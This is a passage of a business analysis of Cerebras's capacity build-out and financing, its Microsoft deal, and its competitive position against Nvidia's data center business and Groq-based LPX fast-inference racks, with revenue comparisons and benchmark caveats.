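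Cerebras has to start spending much faster to deliver the capacity it has sold. It spent $417 million on property and equipment in the second quarter, enough to buy machines for about 40 megawatts at the CS-4's estimated cost. Installing 600 megawatts between October 2026 and June 2027 would cost about $2 billion a quarter. If spending in the next two quarterly reports is still well below that, most of the 700 megawatts probably won't be running by the middle of 2027.

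Feldman said in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, Wheatley reports. The company doesn't appear to have announced a new loan or share sale by December 4. It appears to have enough cash for the next few months, but it is pursuing more sites with gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI has an option on another 1,250 megawatts. The machines for that option alone would cost about $13 billion, even with the CS-4.

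Selling shares to raise money would now dilute existing shareholders more, because the share price has fallen since the IPO. At the December 4 price of $105.36, raising $2 billion would take about 19 million new shares, or 8% of the current total, compared with fewer than 11 million at the IPO price.

Borrowing would avoid that, but lenders will want to know whether OpenAI can pay its bills and how long the machines will last. A bank would be reluctant to make a five-year loan against equipment that might fail after two years.

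## Does the Microsoft deal strengthen Cerebras against Nvidia?

The deal should help Cerebras win other customers, but it barely affects Nvidia. Cerebras sells about as much in a quarter as Nvidia's data center business sells in five hours. Nvidia also has its own fast-inference product, which generated text almost four times as fast as Cerebras in an independent test published in August. Since December 1 the two companies have been partners as well as competitors, so some of Cerebras's future orders could bring Nvidia sales too.

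### Five hours of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That is about 466 times Cerebras's core revenue for the third quarter, which was $230.9 million.

| Cerebras | Amount | Equivalent in Nvidia's data center sales |
|---|---|---|
| Core revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $230.9 million | 4.7 hours |
| Core revenue forecast for 2026 (midpoint) | $950 million | 19 hours |
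| Revenue planned for 2027 | about $2.85 billion | 2.4 days |
| Backlog at the end of September | $26.1 billion | 22 days |

Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and Cerebras's includes rented computing, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to matter.

Cerebras fell further behind Nvidia in sales, although Reuters saw Cerebras's results as a sign of momentum in its push to challenge Nvidia. Cerebras's core revenue grew 70% in a year, while Nvidia's data center revenue grew 110%. As a percentage of Nvidia's sales, Cerebras's fell from 0.27% to 0.21%. Even if Cerebras triples its revenue in 2027 and Nvidia doesn't grow, that percentage will only reach about 0.7%.

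Estimates of Nvidia's market share are less precise. The investment bank Mizuho put it at between 70% and 95% of AI chip sales in 2024. That estimate is old, and Google and Amazon have since installed many more of their own chips. But Cerebras's share would be small anywhere in that range, between 0.15% and 0.2%.

Nvidia could also afford a price war. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter, and it expects 71% to 72% in the current one. Even at 71%, it could cut prices by more than 25% and still earn the 60% gross margin that Cerebras hopes to reach in the long run. It has little reason to cut prices while customers are buying nearly everything it can make.

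### How big is the market for fast inference?

Cerebras competes for only part of Nvidia's business. It sells its machines mainly for inference, so it can't compete for most of what AI companies spend on training. Plenty of inference also doesn't need the speed Cerebras offers, and GPUs are hard to beat on total cost.

Neither company's accounts show how much customers spend on fast inference. Nvidia splits its data center revenue by type of customer but doesn't separate training from inference. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, and smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

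OpenAI's contract with Cerebras gives a rough minimum for the size of the fast inference market. The contract should bring in about $5 billion a year once all 750 megawatts are running, which is 1.2% of the $430 billion a year that Nvidia's data center business now earns. The table shows what share of the market Cerebras would need in 2027 if fast inference were smaller or larger than that.

| Fast inference as a share of Nvidia's data center sales | Size per year | Share Cerebras needs to earn $2.85 billion |
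|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.3 billion | 66% |
| 5% | $21.5 billion | 13% |
| 10% | $43 billion | 7% |

Cerebras can do very well in a market that barely affects Nvidia's financial results. If fast inference stays near 1%, Cerebras has to dominate it. At 5% or more, the market has room for several suppliers, but Nvidia would also have a stronger reason to compete for it.

On its product page, Nvidia projects that adding its fast-inference racks to its GPUs can bring a data center ten times as much revenue per watt. This sales claim assumes that customers will pay much higher prices for the fastest answers. Microsoft will test the same assumption if it sells a fast service on Cerebras machines.

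### What Cerebras gains from Microsoft

Cerebras may gain most from access to the hyperscalers' existing customers. It won't get that access if Microsoft keeps the machines for its own products, and neither company has said whether Microsoft will do so.

A small shift in the hyperscalers' budgets would also greatly increase Cerebras's revenue. At the latest quarter's rate, hyperscalers spend about $240 billion a year with Nvidia. If they moved 1% of that to Cerebras, Nvidia would lose the equivalent of about two days of data center sales, while Cerebras would gain $2.4 billion, two and a half times its expected revenue for 2026.

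The deal is also an endorsement from a company that has its own inference chip and early access to Nvidia's newest systems. Microsoft signed after Nvidia had published the speed of its fast-inference racks, and presumably knew about that result.

A small order would be a weaker endorsement, because Microsoft is large enough to rent a few megawatts of computing capacity just to test a product.

### Do long waits for GPUs help Cerebras?

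Nvidia's figures partly support Feldman's argument that long waits and higher prices for GPUs create an opening for Cerebras. Nvidia's revenue rose 20%, or $19.6 billion, in one quarter, and its gross margin stayed near 75%, as one would expect when buyers compete for a scarce product. Cerebras's wafers avoid some of the components that delay GPU production, so the company may be able to ship sooner.

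But Nvidia is spending heavily to shorten the wait for its GPUs. Its supply commitments, meaning purchases it has promised to make from suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, secwatch.observer reports. The $111 billion increase is more than Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter. If those orders produce enough GPUs, Cerebras will lose the customers who came to it mainly because they couldn't get anything else.

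Wheatley suggests that because much of Cerebras's backlog belongs to OpenAI, other customers don't have to wait as long. That may be true for customers who buy machines and have somewhere to put them, but it is doubtful for those who want to rent, as Microsoft probably does, because they need the same scarce data center space that Cerebras owes OpenAI.

### Why Nvidia is hard to displace at Microsoft

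Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia is already shipping it to Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Nebius. Microsoft and Oracle, two of Cerebras's three hyperscaler customers, are therefore among the first to install it.

People usually attribute Nvidia's hold on the market to its software. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that switches chips has to rewrite or at least retest a lot of code. This protects Nvidia less in Cerebras's market than in training. Cloud customers send text to a model and get text back, and their requests look the same whichever chip handles them. Cerebras or Microsoft still has to adapt each new model to the wafer, but they do it once for all their customers.

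Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, and may soon have more influence over how developers find and run models. Cerebras offers its inference service through the site, so it would rely on a competitor for some of its customers. There is no sign yet that Nvidia would treat Cerebras's service worse than others.

Nvidia also sells networking equipment, Spectrum-X, which it said in August can connect up to 512,000 GPUs in one network. That scale is mostly useful for training and for very large services. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion technology lets companies plug chips they design themselves into its networks and racks. Microsoft could use it to change its mix of chips while keeping the same racks, cooling and cables. Cerebras's machines are harder to swap in and out because they need their own power and cooling systems.

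### Nvidia's fast-inference racks

Until recently, Cerebras could argue that Nvidia had nothing comparable to sell. Nvidia addressed this gap in December 2025 by paying $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a startup that made chips for fast inference. It also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Nvidia's data center business earns $20 billion in 17 days, while Cerebras's market value in early December was about $26 billion.

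The product that followed, Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips called language processing units, or LPUs. Like a Cerebras wafer, an LPU keeps the model in SRAM. Each LPU holds only 500 megabytes, so even a medium-sized model has to be split across more than a hundred of them.

| | Nvidia LPX rack | Cerebras CS-3 | Cerebras CS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 1 wafer | 3 wafers |
| On-chip memory | 128 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
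| Memory bandwidth | 38.4 PB/s | 21.6 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |

Cerebras lost the only direct comparison with Nvidia, although its hardware specifications suggest it should win easily. Nvidia's LPX rack has nearly as much memory as a Cerebras CS-4 but less than a third of the bandwidth.

Artificial Analysis tested the LPX on Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, using 100,000-token prompts. Nvidia reports a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second. Cerebras came second with 882, according to *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) in Pixel Magazine, a Portuguese technology site. With 10,000-token prompts, the LPX ran at almost the same speed, 3,382 tokens per second.

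Nvidia's explanation involves coordination between chips. Coordination also takes up most of the time on a Cerebras wafer. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. If the model uses two bytes per parameter, reading all its weights takes less than 2 microseconds. The wafer spends most of the remaining time calculating, combining results and passing them on.

In an ordinary cluster, a chip requests data from another, waits for confirmation and then competes with other traffic for the connection. The LPX avoids this because Nvidia's software works out a complete timetable before the model starts, setting the clock cycle in which each chip sends and receives each piece of data. Each chip can also send results in 320-byte portions as soon as they are ready, while calculating the rest.

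### How much the benchmark proves

The test may make Nvidia look stronger against Cerebras than it is. Nvidia ran the LPX in its own data center, where it could give the test as much hardware as it liked. If Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's ordinary commercial service, as it does for most suppliers, Cerebras was sharing its machines among paying customers. The test also measured the speed of individual answers, so it doesn't show how many people an LPX rack can serve at once. Pixel Magazine points out that Nvidia hadn't revealed what a rack costs.

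Cerebras almost certainly used the CS-3, since the CS-4 hadn't shipped. But Cerebras says the CS-4 is at most twice as fast, so it would raise the 882 to at most 1,764, about half the speed of the LPX.

Cerebras advertises more than 4,400 tokens per second for the CS-4 on another model, gpt-oss-120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma uses all 31 billion. The figure therefore doesn't show that the CS-4 is faster than the LPX. Nvidia reports a higher median of 4,767 tokens per second when Gemma answers coding questions, but it ran that test itself. A fair comparison would require running the same model on both companies' current machines, and no one appears to have published such a test.

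The largest models may matter more to Microsoft than Gemma does, and the evidence on those models favors Cerebras. OpenAI already runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines. In August, Nvidia's evidence for models of that class was a projection based on a hypothetical version of gpt-oss enlarged to 2 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, holding that model's weights alone would take eight LPX racks, or about eight CS-4s.

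Nvidia does have one design advantage with large models and long prompts. It can divide the work between Rubin GPUs and the LPX in three ways:

- **By stage.** The GPUs read the prompt and the LPX writes the whole answer. This is how Cerebras divides work with AMD's and Amazon's chips.
- **Within each layer.** The GPUs keep the KV cache and handle the step that looks back at it, called attention. The LPX does the rest.
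- **By guessing ahead.** A small model on the LPX proposes several tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks them.

The second method leaves the cache in the GPUs' much larger memory, so long prompts don't use up the scarce memory on the fast chips. But data then has to cross between the racks many times for every token, which makes the connection more important.

The LPX is also new. Nvidia said in August that it was in full production and that Nebius, an AI cloud company, would be the first to adopt it. Nebius was due to install the racks later in the year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, which cites CNBC. Microsoft may have chosen Cerebras in October partly because it could get working machines sooner. That advantage won't last long if Nvidia delivers on time, because Microsoft is already installing the Vera Rubin racks that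 the LPX plugs into.

Groq still exists, but it has gone from competing with Nvidia to using its products. Groq announced that its cloud service will run on LPX racks that it is deploying with Dell. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that some of Groq's former engineers have sued its board. They say that the deal gave Nvidia both the chip and the team behind it, and that the board kept billions of dollars from other shareholders. The dispute is about how Groq's owners divided the money, so it seems unlikely to interrupt Nvidia's sales.

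The Groq deal replaced an independent competitor to Cerebras with a much stronger one. It also supports what Cerebras has argued for years, that GPUs alone aren't the best way to generate text quickly.

### Why would Nvidia work with Cerebras?

Nvidia partnered with Cerebras in December even though it already sells the LPX for generating answers quickly. It may prefer selling some of a customer's chips to selling none. A customer that has settled on Cerebras for fast answers, as OpenAI has with hundreds of megawatts of machines on the way, still needs other chips to process prompts. The partnership adds Nvidia's chips to the options already announced from AMD and Amazon. Nvidia may also expect to sell every LPX rack it can make for a while, in which case the partnership would take away few LPX sales.

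Cerebras probably gains more. Microsoft and Oracle own huge numbers of Nvidia GPUs, and a supported way to combine the two systems would let them add Cerebras's machines without replacing those GPUs. That could turn a small Microsoft order into a larger one, although neither company has connected the partnership to Azure.

Cerebras risks becoming dependent on Nvidia, which sells a substitute, the LPX. Nvidia could later make its GPUs work better with the LPX than with Cerebras's wafers, or sell GPUs and the LPX together at a discount. Cerebras has some protection because it also works with AMD and Amazon.

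### Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia's most serious competition probably comes from its own largest customers. Google has designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for more than a decade and rents them out through its cloud. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them. Google is the only one of the three biggest cloud companies that hasn't announced a deal with Cerebras.

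Amazon pairs its Trainium chips with Cerebras's, but if a later Trainium generates text quickly enough, Amazon could stop using Cerebras for decode. Microsoft could do the same with its Maia chips.

Nvidia's figures may already reflect the hyperscalers' use of their own chips. Its sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, while its sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%, based on the same figures. Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue therefore fell from roughly 69% to 56%. Nvidia might also have chosen to send more of its scarce GPUs to smaller buyers. Cerebras is much too small to have caused the shift.

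AMD competes with Nvidia in GPUs and has an interest in Cerebras doing well, because a buyer that pairs AMD's GPUs with Cerebras's wafers gets fast answers without buying anything from Nvidia. AMD has no fast decode product of its own to match the LPX. Nvidia's partnership with Cerebras weakens AMD's offer, since customers can now combine the same wafers with the Nvidia GPUs that most of them already own.

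### What analysts think of Cerebras's position

Analysts mostly accept that Cerebras's hardware is fast but question whether it is economical. Stratechery objects that the wafer makes little sense once a model is too large for the wafer's memory. The same objection applies to Nvidia's LPX, which needs about as many racks as Cerebras needs CS-4s.

The Microsoft deal gives these analysts little new evidence. Outsiders can only estimate the cost of serving each customer. Microsoft's engineers can measure it, and Microsoft may have signed partly for that reason, but it hasn't published any results.

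### Does Huang's resignation matter to buyers?

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, president and director on November 12, the day Cerebras reported its results. Nvidia announced that the resignation took effect immediately. It can't have influenced Microsoft, which had already signed with Cerebras.

Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running Nvidia while the board looks inside and outside the company for a permanent successor to Jensen Huang. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

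*Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the departure worried investors, but buyers have less reason for concern in the short run. Chip companies design products years ahead, and Nvidia has already promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and production. Five days after the resignation, Kress said the company's "roadmap is on track." Almost any interim chief executive would say that, but Vera Rubin was already shipping.

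Nvidia's forecast is more useful than its results, because the results cover a period before Huang left and the forecast came afterward. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion this quarter, up 12%, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so weekly sales would rise by only about 4%, compared with 20% the previous quarter. The slowdown could reflect caution or limited supply, and nothing suggests that customers canceled orders because Huang left.

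The change could matter more for decisions Nvidia hasn't made yet, such as what to build after its current generation of chips and how closely to work with competitors. The Cerebras partnership came 19 days after Huang resigned. Such agreements usually take longer than that to negotiate, so talks probably began under him, and his permanent successor will decide how far to take the partnership.
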